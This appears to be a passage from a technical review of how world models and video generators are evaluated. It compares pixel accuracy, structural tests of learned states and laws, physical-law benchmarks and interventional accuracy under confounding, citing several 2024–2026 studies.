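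Veo 3.1, Google's video generator, scored 0.66 for image quality and 0.12 for how closely the robot arm followed its true path. CtrlWorld, a model built for robots, scored 0.35 and 0.48 on the same measures. Human raters still ranked Veo 3.1 and another general-purpose generator highest, even for obeying physics. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Veo because CtrlWorld receives the robot's actions, while Veo receives only a written instruction, which can't specify the exact path.

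### Latent spaces built for pictures

Some encoders learn to compress an image so that a decoder can reconstruct it accurately. Others learn features for recognising what the image contains. Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, where they call the second kind semantic. They trained the same kind of transition model with each type of encoder, using about 60,000 demonstrations by a real robot arm. They then ran a robot policy inside each model, and two vision-language models judged whether the generated video showed the task completed.

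The table compares the VAE, a standard reconstruction encoder, with V-JEPA 2.1, a semantic encoder. The last column shows the correlation between the true actions and the actions a separate network inferred from consecutive predicted latent states.

| Encoder | Size of transition model | LPIPS | FVD | Rollouts judged successful | Action correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | small | 0.218 | 6.8 | 16.9% | 0.48 |
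| V-JEPA 2.1 | small | 0.176 | 5.5 | 34.4% | 0.78 |
| VAE | large | 0.168 | 3.5 | 35.0% | 0.51 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | large | 0.172 | 5.4 | 35.0% | 0.80 |

At the small size, the semantic encoder did better than the VAE on both picture accuracy and judged success. At the large size, the VAE had a much better FVD and equal success, but far less about the actions could still be inferred from its latent states. Nilaksh and colleagues conclude that visual fidelity alone is not enough to choose a model.

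The action test is weaker evidence about the dynamics than it looks. When the network that infers actions was given the VAE's encodings of real images, its correlation was also only 0.51. The test therefore detected no further loss from the large transition model, and the shortfall comes from the encoding. A second test searched for the action that reproduces a real transition, and the search was again less accurate with the VAE. However, the search starts from the true action, so even a model that ignored actions could end up with a modest error.

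Their own figures support image accuracy as a measure more strongly than their conclusion suggests. Across the nine small models they compare in detail, LPIPS has a correlation of −0.73 with judged success, so more accurate pictures went with more success. The image-quality score, which makes no comparison with the true outcome, has a correlation of −0.40, so models with sharper-looking pictures did slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues found the same split. Much of the pattern among the small models reflects the gap between the two families of encoder. Among the eight large models, whose success rates are closer together, the correlation with LPIPS weakens to −0.35.

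All of these success rates were measured inside the models, with no real trials to check them against. Because the policy and the judges see only the decoded images, the rates may also favour models that produce better images.

### The evidence for pixel accuracy

The strongest case for predicting pixels well comes from Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*. They tested several designs on seven simulated control tasks with 64-by-64 images, using the cross-entropy method to plan. One design predicted only rewards, and the others predicted images as well. The reward-only design usually did worse, even though a planner chooses between plans by their predicted rewards. When all the designs learned from the same recordings, it scored 217 on a running task, while the best image-predicting design scored 503.

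They then shrank two of the image-predicting designs to several sizes, which made the predictions less accurate. For each task, they correlated the prediction error with the agent's final score. The table shows the results for the design that predicts each image from earlier images and reads the reward off the predicted image. A correlation near −1 means that lower error went with a higher score.

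| Task | Image error and score | Reward error and score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | −0.96 | −0.09 |
| Cart-pole, swinging up | −0.94 | −0.69 |
| Cart-pole, balancing | −0.93 | −0.85 |
| Walker, walking | −0.72 | 0.94 |
| Reaching a target | −0.36 | 0.63 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 0.08 | 0.33 |

Image error correlated strongly with the score on the first three tasks and fairly strongly on the fourth. Higher reward error often went with higher scores. Results were similar for the other design, which predicts in latent space. Its correlations between image error and score ranged from −0.74 to −0.92 on four tasks and were close to zero on finger spinning and ball catching.

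The near-zero result for ball catching means little, because models of every size scored close to the maximum. Finger spinning is a real exception, because its scores varied widely (mean 185, standard deviation 87) and image error explained almost none of that variation.

Reward error probably predicted scores poorly because of how the agents got their data. Each agent collected its own while learning, so its model affected which states it visited. Babaeizadeh and colleagues suggest that a model with some errors may be too optimistic about unfamiliar states, which leads the agent to explore them and improves its later training data. When every design learned from the same fixed recordings, lower reward error was associated with higher scores on five of the seven tasks. The paper doesn't report the corresponding correlations for image error on fixed data, so its results don't establish that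 image accuracy is the better predictor when exploration plays no role.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different quantities. Babaeizadeh and colleagues measured the error against the true next images. The visual score that failed to predict success in *World-in-World* was computed without the true images, and the overall score in *WorldArena* combines both kinds of measure. A model can generate a sharp, attractive video of the wrong event, and only a comparison with the true outcome will penalise it.

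Image error is also more informative when the models being compared share a design. Within one design, a larger network tends to improve in every respect, so image error can serve as a general sign of how well it has learned. The link is weaker between designs that differ in training data, encoder and input type. For example, Veo 3.1 produces better images than CtrlWorld because it was trained differently, but that training taught it little about how this particular robot moves.

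The content of the images probably also matters. In the simulated control tasks, the scene is simple and the moving body is usually large in the frame, so a model has to get the body's position right to get the pixels right. In a cluttered kitchen, most pixels show things that never move, so a model can reproduce nearly all of them while misplacing the one cup the robot needs. No study has varied the size of the important object while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is untested.

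### Masks and object tracking

An obvious repair is to count only the pixels that matter. With a weight $m_i$ for each pixel, the error becomes

$$E_m = \frac{\sum_i m_i(\hat x_i - x_i)^2}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Setting $m_i = 1$ on the true ball and 0 elsewhere gives the empty frame an error of 1 and the frame with the bright background an error of 0, but an entirely white frame also gets 0. The other pixels need some weight so that the score still penalises invented objects. In this example, counting the ball's pixels three times and all others once is enough to rank the frame with the bright background above the empty one.

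To use a mask, someone has to decide which objects matter and mark them in every test frame, or trust another network to do so. The choice of objects also ties the score to one task. A mask on the Breakout ball leaves out the bricks, and a mask made for picking up a cup leaves out the towel that the robot may have to fold next.

Applying the same idea during training is riskier. Babaeizadeh and colleagues trained a model to predict only the central part of each image from the whole image. Its control scores fell as the predicted area shrank. A central crop is much cruder than a mask on chosen objects, but the result suggests that predicting apparently irrelevant pixels can help a model learn.

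Tracking compares objects' positions instead of pixel colours. For the ball, one would report how often the model draws it and, when it does, how far it is from its true position. The brightness of the background then doesn't affect the result. Shang and colleagues do something similar for the robot arm. They use a segmentation network to draw a box around the arm in every frame, then measure how far the predicted path is from the true one using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence to fit another. CtrlWorld beat Veo 3.1 on this measure.

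The measure also misses some errors. Time warping keeps it from penalizing delays, as in the pendulum example. A box shows roughly where the arm is but not whether the gripper has closed, and the measure doesn't follow the object being moved. The tracker can fail on generated frames, where an arm may be smeared or doubled.

Tracking a grid of points instead of chosen ones brings back the original problem, because most of the points fall on the background. Nilaksh and colleagues placed a 16-by-16 grid on the first frame and counted how many points stayed trackable through the video. The small models all scored between 0.54 and 0.58, although their judged success rates differed by a factor of two. A point can also stay trackable while moving to the wrong place.

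Some of the state never appears in the picture. A gripper that barely holds a cup can look the same as one that holds it firmly until the cup slips. For this reason, *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) adds touch data to the benchmark, which requires recordings from robots with touch sensors. It also adds tests on real robots.

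## Whether the model has the right states and laws

A model is structurally accurate if it draws the same distinctions between states as the environment does and moves from one state to the next by the same rules. Its predictions about everything that can follow should be the same for two histories of observations and actions that lead to the same true state, and different for histories with different possible futures. For example, a gripper about to drop its cup may look like one that holds it firmly, but their futures differ, so a model that treats them as the same state has the wrong states, even if it generates good images.

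### A robot with three battery levels

Suppose a robot's battery is full, half full or empty, and starts full. The robot accepts ten commands. "Move" uses half the battery's capacity and is illegal when the battery is empty. "Charge" fills the battery from any level. The other eight commands, such as "beep" and "blink", are always legal and don't affect the battery level. So all ten commands are legal when the battery is full or half full, and nine are legal when it is empty.

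A model can make mostly legal predictions without keeping any record of the battery. If it always gives each command a probability of one tenth, 96.7% of its predictions are legal, assuming the three battery levels are equally common. If it always predicts "beep", all of its predictions are legal.

The same ten commands are legal with a full battery and a half-full one, so looking one command ahead can't distinguish them. The sequence "move, move" can, because the second move is illegal if the battery started half full. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two tests for environments with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them.

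The sequence compression test uses two histories that end in the same state. "Move" and "move, charge, move" both leave the battery half full, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. A model that counts moves but not charges would allow another move after the shorter history but not the longer one. The sequence distinction test uses histories that end in different states, and checks whether the model correctly identifies the continuations that are allowed after one but not the other.

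To define the scores, let $L(q)$ be the set of command sequences that are legal from state $q$. Let $L_m(h)$ be the set that the model allows after history $h$, meaning that it gives every command in the sequence a probability above a small threshold, such as 0.01. The boundary $B(q_1, q_2)$ contains the sequences that are legal from $q_1$ but become illegal from $q_2$ at their last command, such as "move, move" for a full and a half-full battery. The model's boundary $B_m(h_1, h_2)$ has the same definition with $L_m$ in place of $L$. Then

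$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B(q_1,q_2) \cap (L_m(h_1)\setminus L_m(h_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m(h_1,h_2) \cap (L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m(h_1,h_2)|}$$

Recall is the share of sequences separating the two histories in the environment that also separate them in the model. Precision is the share of sequences separating them in the model that also do so in the environment. If both histories end in the same state, no sequence should separate them, so the compression score is 1 when the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. The model with no memory treats all histories alike, so its compression score is perfect but its distinction recall is 0.

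Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that predicts exactly which symbols can legally come next after every history has recovered the whole machine, but a model whose predictions are only nearly right may not have. In their example, players drop disks into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that ignores the board and picks columns at random predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

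### Taxi routes and board games

They applied the tests to transformers, networks that predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. Each sequence was a route through Manhattan, written as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest paths and another from 91 million random walks. They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the current intersection from each model's internal state.

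| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection found by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model also produced the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But it passed the compression test for only a tenth of the states, so it usually allowed different continuations depending on how a taxi had reached the same intersection.

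The random-walk model's score of 0.50 can result from a low error rate, because the test samples 30 continuations for each pair of histories and fails the pair if any one of them causes a disagreement. A 2.3% chance of disagreement per continuation would be enough to fail half of all pairs. The same model scored 1.00 when tested only one turn ahead.

Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 routes from the random-walk model and drew the street map those routes implied. They added a false street only when a route could not be drawn with real ones. The resulting map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into routes from the true map at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random errors in following a correct map.

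Another test added detours. At each turn, with some probability, a random legal turn replaced the model's choice, and the model continued from there. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

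The model with the worse structural scores broke down almost at once when it had to take detours. This may be due as much to its training data as to its map, because the shortest paths it was trained on never contain a wrong turn. The random-walk model, whose training data contained many wrong turns, handled detours at half of all turns even though the map drawn from its routes made no sense as a whole.

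A comparison of two models of the board game Othello, one trained on tournament games and the other on synthetic games, supports the same conclusion. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests of legal moves and internal states, but the tournament model's compression score was 0.00 and the synthetic-game model's was 0.98. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of each model's moves, the tournament model completed a valid game 5% of the time and the synthetic-game model 97%. Next-move prediction can therefore teach a network the right states, at least in a game with fixed rules and training data that is varied enough.

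### What a probe can't tell us

A linear probe recovered the taxi's location from the shortest-path model 91% of the time, but the model failed the compression test for 90% of states. Such a gap can arise when a probe finds information that the model never uses. In the earlier example of a white ball of fixed size on a black image, the ball's horizontal position is the average column of the white pixels, which is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A linear probe on the raw image can therefore recover the position exactly, without any model.

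The earlier probes of LeWorldModel did not test its transitions, and would not have done so even with a better encoder. If an encoder output exactly a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the probe would score perfectly whether we attached the correct equations of motion, a rule that freezes the pendulum, or a rule with gravity reversed. Decoding the predicted latent states, as Cheung and He did, also tests the transitions, but only for the states and actions in the test data. We can also change the encoded angle and check whether the later predictions change as they should. If they stay the same, the model isn't using the angle that the probe found.

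The result can also depend on how the evaluator describes the state. In Othello, probes give different results depending on whether the evaluator labels each tile as black or white or labels it relative to the player whose turn it is, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examine how the model learns a new task instead of looking inside it. Any learner has to generalise from limited examples, and its inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations to others. A model with the right states should treat inputs in the same state alike when it generalises. The procedure for the robot's battery would be as follows.

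1. List the states the model is supposed to have, here full, half full and empty.
2. Invent a task whose answer depends only on the state, by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1.
3. Train a copy of the model on 100 histories with these labels.
4. Use that copy to label a fixed set of other histories.
5. Repeat with 100 sets of random labels, starting each time from the original model, and compare the predicted labels for pairs of histories.

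Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after history $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label predicted by the copy trained on dataset $D$. The two scores are

$$R = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad D_{\text{diff}} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) \ne \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big)$$

$R$ measures how well the model respects states, and $D_{\text{diff}}$ measures how well it distinguishes them. Because the labels are random, even a perfect learner gives two different states the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescaled both scores so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

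For a walker moving along a line with five positions, every model's top prediction was a legal step 100% of the time. But on this test, the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, while an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them.

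The models seem to have learned a coarser set of states than the environment's. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards that allowed the same next moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards that didn't. A model trained to draw the board often got tiles wrong but drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. A model like this would tend to treat the full and half-full batteries as one state, because both allow the same ten commands.

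### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

The same paper trains a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, then tests whether it has learned Newton's laws. On new systems, the transformer's $R^2$ was above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicts no movement.

In the inductive bias probe, each invented task was a linear function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues compared the trained copies with a learner that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

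The model was then trained to predict the size of the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions on each of five random samples of solar systems, and found a different formula each time. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When a simple learner with access to the true state supplied the predictions, the search found Newton's law all five times.

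The test is difficult because a small planet's mass can't be inferred from its orbit around a heavy sun. Doubling the mass doubles the force on the planet but leaves the orbit almost unchanged. To compensate, the researchers included two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, and again got a wrong formula.

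The predicted orbits may still have roughly followed Newton's laws. Three positions close together in time determine a planet's acceleration, approximately $(x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1})/\Delta t^2$, so accurate positions imply roughly correct accelerations. The model could predict the motion but did not apply the law to a question about force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) likens this to the difference between Kepler's geometric description of orbits and Newton's explanation of them, and notes that the reason for the failure remained unclear.

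Vafa and colleagues also report that models with better probe scores learn new tasks better, but their data don't support this. They trained five kinds of network, with and without earlier training on Othello moves, to answer three questions about the board. Across the ten networks, they report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy on each question and a ratio of the two probe scores, but they omit the signs. Correlations calculated from the published scores have the same sizes but are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate. Much of this pattern comes from one network that had no earlier Othello training and had an extreme ratio.

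What a network learns from prediction can evidently help with a new task even when the network does badly on the probe. In a direct comparison, earlier training on Othello moves raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more tiles from 75% to 96%. Yet its probe score for respecting states stayed at about 0.70, and its score for distinguishing them fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

### Physical laws in generated video

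In 2024, researchers trained video generators from scratch on simulated balls that moved steadily, collided or fell. For steady motion within the training range, the best model's velocity error was 0.012, close to the measurement limit of 0.010. The error rose to 0.427 for sizes and speeds outside that range, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it. More data helped with new combinations of familiar objects, where the share of implausible videos fell from 67% to 10%. Outside the training range, the models seemed to imitate the nearest training example. For example, after training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model might make a slow ball reverse direction.

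Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, had more success with generators already trained on large video collections. They adapted six such generators using 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They used only the ordinary video-generation loss, with no term for any physical law. Each model then generated 12 seconds of video from a first frame and the ceiling's motion, and software tracked the lamp in the result.

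The tests covered three properties of a real pendulum, each of which requires a more complete model than the one before. A pendulum resonates, so it swings most when the ceiling moves at close to its natural frequency. Its rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so a sideways displacement $x$ from the pivot raises the lamp by $D - \sqrt{D^2 - x^2}$, where $D$ is its distance from the pivot. Wide swings also take longer than narrow ones:

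$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \dots\right)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the largest angle in radians and $T_n$ the period of very small swings. A swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees. This nonlinear effect made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, so a model could have ignored it at almost no cost in error.

All six models reproduced the resonance, and five kept the lamp close to its circle. The same five gave wide swings a longer period if they first saw two seconds of true motion. These results are good evidence that ordinary video training can teach a model to follow a law on unseen cases, though they don't show that the network contains anything like the equation.

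### Law, state and propagation

Most of the models failed when given only a single picture of the lamp held at a wide angle. Only Wan lengthened the period correctly, and only with three of four random seeds. Hunyuan had the second-lowest position error on the main test (22.3 mm, against Wan's 18.7 mm), but its lamp stayed motionless in the air when released from 60 degrees. When Hunyuan was instead given two seconds of real motion ending in the same pose, the lamp swung, and wider swings correctly took longer. Hunyuan could reproduce the law but couldn't infer the starting state from one frame.

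A model can also learn the law and start from a good state but then lose track of the state. These generators produce two seconds of video at a time and start each new stretch from the last frames of the previous one. Li and colleagues replaced those frames with true ones, which removed 61% to 76% of the horizontal error after the first two seconds, so most of that error had carried over from earlier stretches. *Apple-$\pi$* (2026) found a related weakness in video models, which generally did worse when the outcome of one physical law set the starting conditions for another than when a scene involved a single law.

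Position error can make a model's physics look worse or better than it is. Li and colleagues also trained one version of Wan on the lamp, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on the floor. Removing some small added components made its position error on the lamp 4.5 times larger, mostly because the lamp swung as if it hung 10% closer to the ceiling, but the lamp's motion still had all three pendulum properties. For the rocking block, starting each stretch from true frames cut the error by about a fifth, but the block still lost less than half as much speed as it should have when it hit the floor.

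In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) found that video generators can fail to read the state in real footage. The researchers collected 1,487 clips of accidents and cut each at the moment when the accident became unavoidable. Given only the frames before the cut, the generators tended to continue with a routine action. For example, a stumbling child might run on. They came closer to the real outcome when they also received a written forecast that another AI model had made from the same frames. The generators were therefore better at depicting the accident than at inferring it from the footage.

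### An examination with 40 experiments

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video generators on 40 experiments in mechanics, optics, fluids, heat and electromagnetism. Many of the tests use ratios, which can be measured without knowing the scale of the scene. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, and two pendulums of equal length should have the same period whatever they weigh.

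Each generator made four videos per experiment, for a total of 1,280. A vision-language model gave each video a consistency score $C$ for whether the objects and events stayed clear enough to measure. Tracking and measuring software supplied a physics score $P$. With both out of 100, the total was

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.15\,C + 0.85\,P & \text{if } C \ge 80 \\ 0.15\,C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

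The best generator, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.8, and the worst averaged 18.8. All eight generators scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels. Every video of a ball in free fall passed the consistency check, but the average total score was 26.6. Consistency contributes 12 to 15 of those points, so the average physics score was about 14 to 17. The balls were easy to follow, but the distance they fell did not grow with the square of the time.

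To check the measurements, Gao and colleagues scored 480 animations computed from the correct equations. The average score was 97.5. Clean animations are easier to measure than generated videos, so tracking mistakes could still affect the generated videos' scores. When ranking pairs of videos of the same experiment, the physics score matched a human judge's choice 51.6% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 56.6% of the time.

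A low total score can have several causes. Only 57% of the videos for the hardest experiments passed the consistency check, and the rest got no credit for physics. The generators also started from a single picture and a written prompt. Hunyuan's video of a motionless lamp would fail such a test, even though the model follows the pendulum's law when its input includes some motion. The test is therefore better evidence about whether a generator's videos can be trusted than about which laws it has learned.

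### Does a useful model need the true law?

One can object that these requirements are too strict. Kepler's ellipses accurately predicted the planets' motions before anyone knew the law of gravity, and the shortest-path taxi model gives excellent directions on open roads despite its incoherent states. Value equivalence, covered in a later section, is a weaker requirement that lets a model ignore any distinction that doesn't affect the relevant values.

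The usual reply is that a model with the right states and laws will cope when conditions change, while one with convenient shortcuts will not. The taxi detours fit this reply, as do the results of *TAILOR*, a benchmark of 80 tasks with tools by Li, Hong and colleagues (2026). Image and video generators did worse with an unusual but suitable tool, such as a coin instead of a screwdriver, than with the normal one. They also did worse than normal with a tool that could not work. A vision-language model assigned the scores, which don't measure any law directly, but the drop suggests that the generators relied partly on familiar pairings of tools and tasks.

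The lamp experiments support the reply only in part. Two smaller networks trained from scratch on the lamp videos had about half of Wan's error on held-out cases. Given two seconds of true motion, they also correctly lengthened the period of wide swings. But when a scene contained three hanging objects, the small networks merged them into one in the centre, because every training video showed a single object there. All six pretrained generators kept the objects apart. For lamps that hung lower or higher than any in the training videos, Wan's swing period fell outside the training range in the right direction in all 36 tests, while the small networks' periods did so in only 14 to 18.

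The small networks had low error and the right law on familiar scenes, but they failed to transfer to new scenes because they couldn't recognise the states there. If the likely changes are known in advance, testing the model under those changes gives the most direct evidence, as with the taxi detours. Structural tests are most valuable when nobody can list the changes beforehand, but passing them shows only that the model has the states and laws that the evaluator thought to test.

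## Whether the model predicts the effects of untried actions

A planner compares actions that the data-collecting policy may never have taken in the current state. The model must therefore predict what would follow if someone set the action from outside, whatever the policy would have done. A model that predicts this correctly has interventional accuracy. Error on held-out recordings instead measures how well the model predicts what followed the actions the policy chose.

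### Seeing an action and setting it

The two kinds of prediction correspond to two conditional distributions:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(s' \mid s, do(a))$$

The first describes the recorded transitions in which the policy took action $a$ in state $s$. The second describes what happens when someone takes $a$ in state $s$ regardless of the policy. The $do$ notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Yu and colleagues call the second kind of prediction interventional and avoid the word "counterfactual", which technically refers to what would have happened in one particular past episode with all its chance events unchanged.

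The distributions can differ when a variable $u$, missing from the recorded state, affects both the policy's choice and the outcome:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_u P(s' \mid s, a, u)\,P(u \mid s, a), \qquad P(s' \mid s, do(a)) = \sum_u P(s' \mid s, a, u)\,P(u \mid s)$$

Observing the action gives evidence about $u$ because the policy's choice of action depended on $u$, but setting the action leaves the probabilities of $u$ unchanged.

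### A heater that seems to cool the room

Suppose a window is open half the time, and a controller turns on the heater only when the window is open. The table gives the next temperature in each case. The logs contain only the two cases in bold.

| | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Window open | 10 | **15** |
| Window closed | **20** | 25 |

A model that doesn't receive the window's state will learn that the next temperature is 15 with heating and 20 without. Its error on held-out logs is zero, yet it predicts that heating makes the room 5 degrees colder than it would be without heating.

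If someone set the heater without regard to the window, the room would average 20 degrees with heating and 15 without. A planner using this model to keep the room warm would leave the heater off. The model would predict 20 degrees, but the room would average 15. More logs from the same controller wouldn't help, because they would show the same two averages as the existing logs.

### When logs are enough

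Yu and colleagues give two conditions under which logs determine the effects of actions: no hidden variable influences both the policy's choice and the outcome, and the data cover the relevant actions in the relevant states.

Adding the window to the model's input meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose the model predicts 20 degrees, plus $b$ if the window is open, plus $c$ if the heater is on. The model fits the logs whenever $b + c = -5$. The true values are $b = -10$ and $c = 5$, but a model with $b = -5$ and $c = 0$ fits equally well and predicts that the heater has no effect. Nam and colleagues prove that such a model can exist whenever the state fully determines the policy's action, as in the earlier cart-pole example.

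A model can also get the heater's effect wrong when the logs cover every case. Suppose the controller tosses a coin one time in ten to set the heater, and otherwise follows its old rule. The logs now contain all four cases. But if the window is still hidden, the room averages 15.5 with heating and 19.5 without, so heating seems to cool it. Using only the steps with a coin toss gives the right averages, 20 and 15, because the coin doesn't depend on the window.

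In simulators and many laboratory set-ups, the log holds everything the controller used, so the first condition is met and coverage is the main worry. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by dividing how often the planner takes an action in a given scene by how often the data-collecting policy took it. This ratio is like the factor $C$ in the earlier bound on one-step error. If the ratio is 50, giving those rare examples 50 times the weight in training can correct the imbalance, though the result then depends on few examples. The paper takes its reweighting method from *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026). If the logs never contain the action, there is nothing to reweight, and someone has to collect new data.

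Kim and colleagues combine coverage with an estimate of the model's error to decide which of a planner's decisions to trust. On a simulated task of pushing objects across a table, the trusted decisions fell short of the best available action by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for the others. The visual quality of the predicted videos did not separate good decisions from bad ones. However, the check is reliable only if there is no hidden common cause. The heater model that lacks the window would pass, because it has no error on held-out logs and both heater settings are common in them.

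### Actions inferred from video

Videos of people at work are plentiful but lack action records, so many developers train a second network to infer an action label from consecutive frames. Using these videos weakens both conditions. People react to things a camera doesn't show, such as the weight of a cup, so hidden common causes are likely. Coverage is also hard to judge, because a robot's command may not correspond to any inferred label. Yu and colleagues add that even resetting the environment doesn't solve the problem, because the step from video to action is learned and makes errors.

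The labels can also encode things that aren't actions. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* that a labelling network usually learns by reconstructing the next frame, so its labels can include anything that helps with reconstruction, such as camera movement. They examined DreamDojo, a robot world model trained with such labels. Two identical frames should give a label near zero, but by two measures DreamDojo's label for them was at least 12 times as large as a corrected version's.

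In the reported examples, DreamDojo's robot kept moving when the commanded action was zero, and it failed to reproduce a motion when given the actions from another video. Correcting the labels reduced the error in following actions by 42% in a 2-billion-parameter model and by 26% in a 14-billion-parameter one, before either model was adapted to real robot commands.

### Tests that need no new experiment

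Some tests of whether a model uses its action input don't require running the environment again. An evaluator can change the action, keep the state fixed, and measure how much the prediction changes. The evaluator can also shuffle the actions among transitions, as Cheung and He did, and see whether the error rises, or try to recover the action from the predicted change in state.

The table shows these tests applied to two heater models that both fit the logs perfectly. The first leaves out the window and predicts that heating cools the room. The second includes the window, but its predictions do not depend on the heater.

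| Test | Predicts that heating cools | Ignores the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out logs | passes | passes |
| Change in prediction when the action changes | passes | fails |
| Rise in error when actions are shuffled | passes | fails |
| Recovery of the logged action | passes | passes |
| Setting the heater in the real room | fails | fails |

The second model ignores the action but still passes the recovery test. It predicts 15 degrees only when the window is open, which is also when the controller heated, so the logged action can be inferred from the prediction. Choosing the actions at random would make this model fail the test, but the first model would still pass because its predictions do depend on the action, though in the wrong direction.

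*SelfWAM* (2026) uses *WorldArena*'s measure of how much generated videos differ to test the effect of changing the action, and acknowledges that the measure has this limit. Recovering the action has a similar limit, because a feature can reveal the action even when the predicted effect is wrong. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) uses recovery to define which features of a video are relevant to actions.

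Checking the direction of the response gives more information. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) varied the steering input of two driving models, a regression model and a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The rank correlation between the steering and the scene's sideways shift was 0.81 for the diffusion model and −0.18 for the regression model. The diffusion model's shift was detectable in 18 of 40 scenes, and its direction was right in all 18. When the paper tried to recover the steering from the predicted future, the error was 0.67 times that of guessing for the diffusion model and 1.24 times for the regression model.

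When the action changes, a model's predictions can also change in the right direction but by too little. On Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, *Target-Consistent Action Guidance via Semi-Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Drifting World Models* (2026) found that every model it trained responded less than it should to changes in the action. These models would still have passed a test that checks only whether predictions change with the action.

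Shuffling results can also be misleading, since the error may rise only because the shuffled pair of state and action is unfamiliar to the model. The error may also stay flat for a good model if the action has little real effect, for example when a robot pushes against a wall.

### Branching from the same state

The direct test is to reset the environment to one state, try different actions, and compare each real outcome with the prediction. Yu and colleagues define the interventional prediction error as the average distance between predicted and real trajectories, measured on variables that matter for the task, such as the position of an object. They also suggest comparing how far apart two actions lead in the model and in reality. The distance alone isn't enough, because heating changes the temperature by 5 degrees in both the room and the faulty model. One has to subtract the changes with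 their signs:

$$\big[\hat s'(a) - \hat s'(a')\big] - \big[s'(a) - s'(a')\big]$$

This is zero for a correct model and $-5 - 5 = -10$ for the heater model that lacks the window.

Exact resets usually require a simulator. On a real robot, an evaluator can put the objects back in place, but friction or grip may have changed. The starting points also matter. If an evaluator branched only from moments when the logged controller was heating, the window would be open in every test. Even with branching, an evaluator can't be certain how well the model predicts the effects of actions that nobody tried.

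In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,750 such tests on 50 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. They used the expert's own actions, expert actions from a different starting state, slightly altered expert actions, actions from learned policies, and samples from the whole feasible range. The simulator supplied the true outcome each time, including failures. A separate network estimated the path of the robot's hands from the generated video. It was accurate to 3.3 millimetres and 1.4 degrees on the simulator's videos, but may be less accurate on distorted generated ones.

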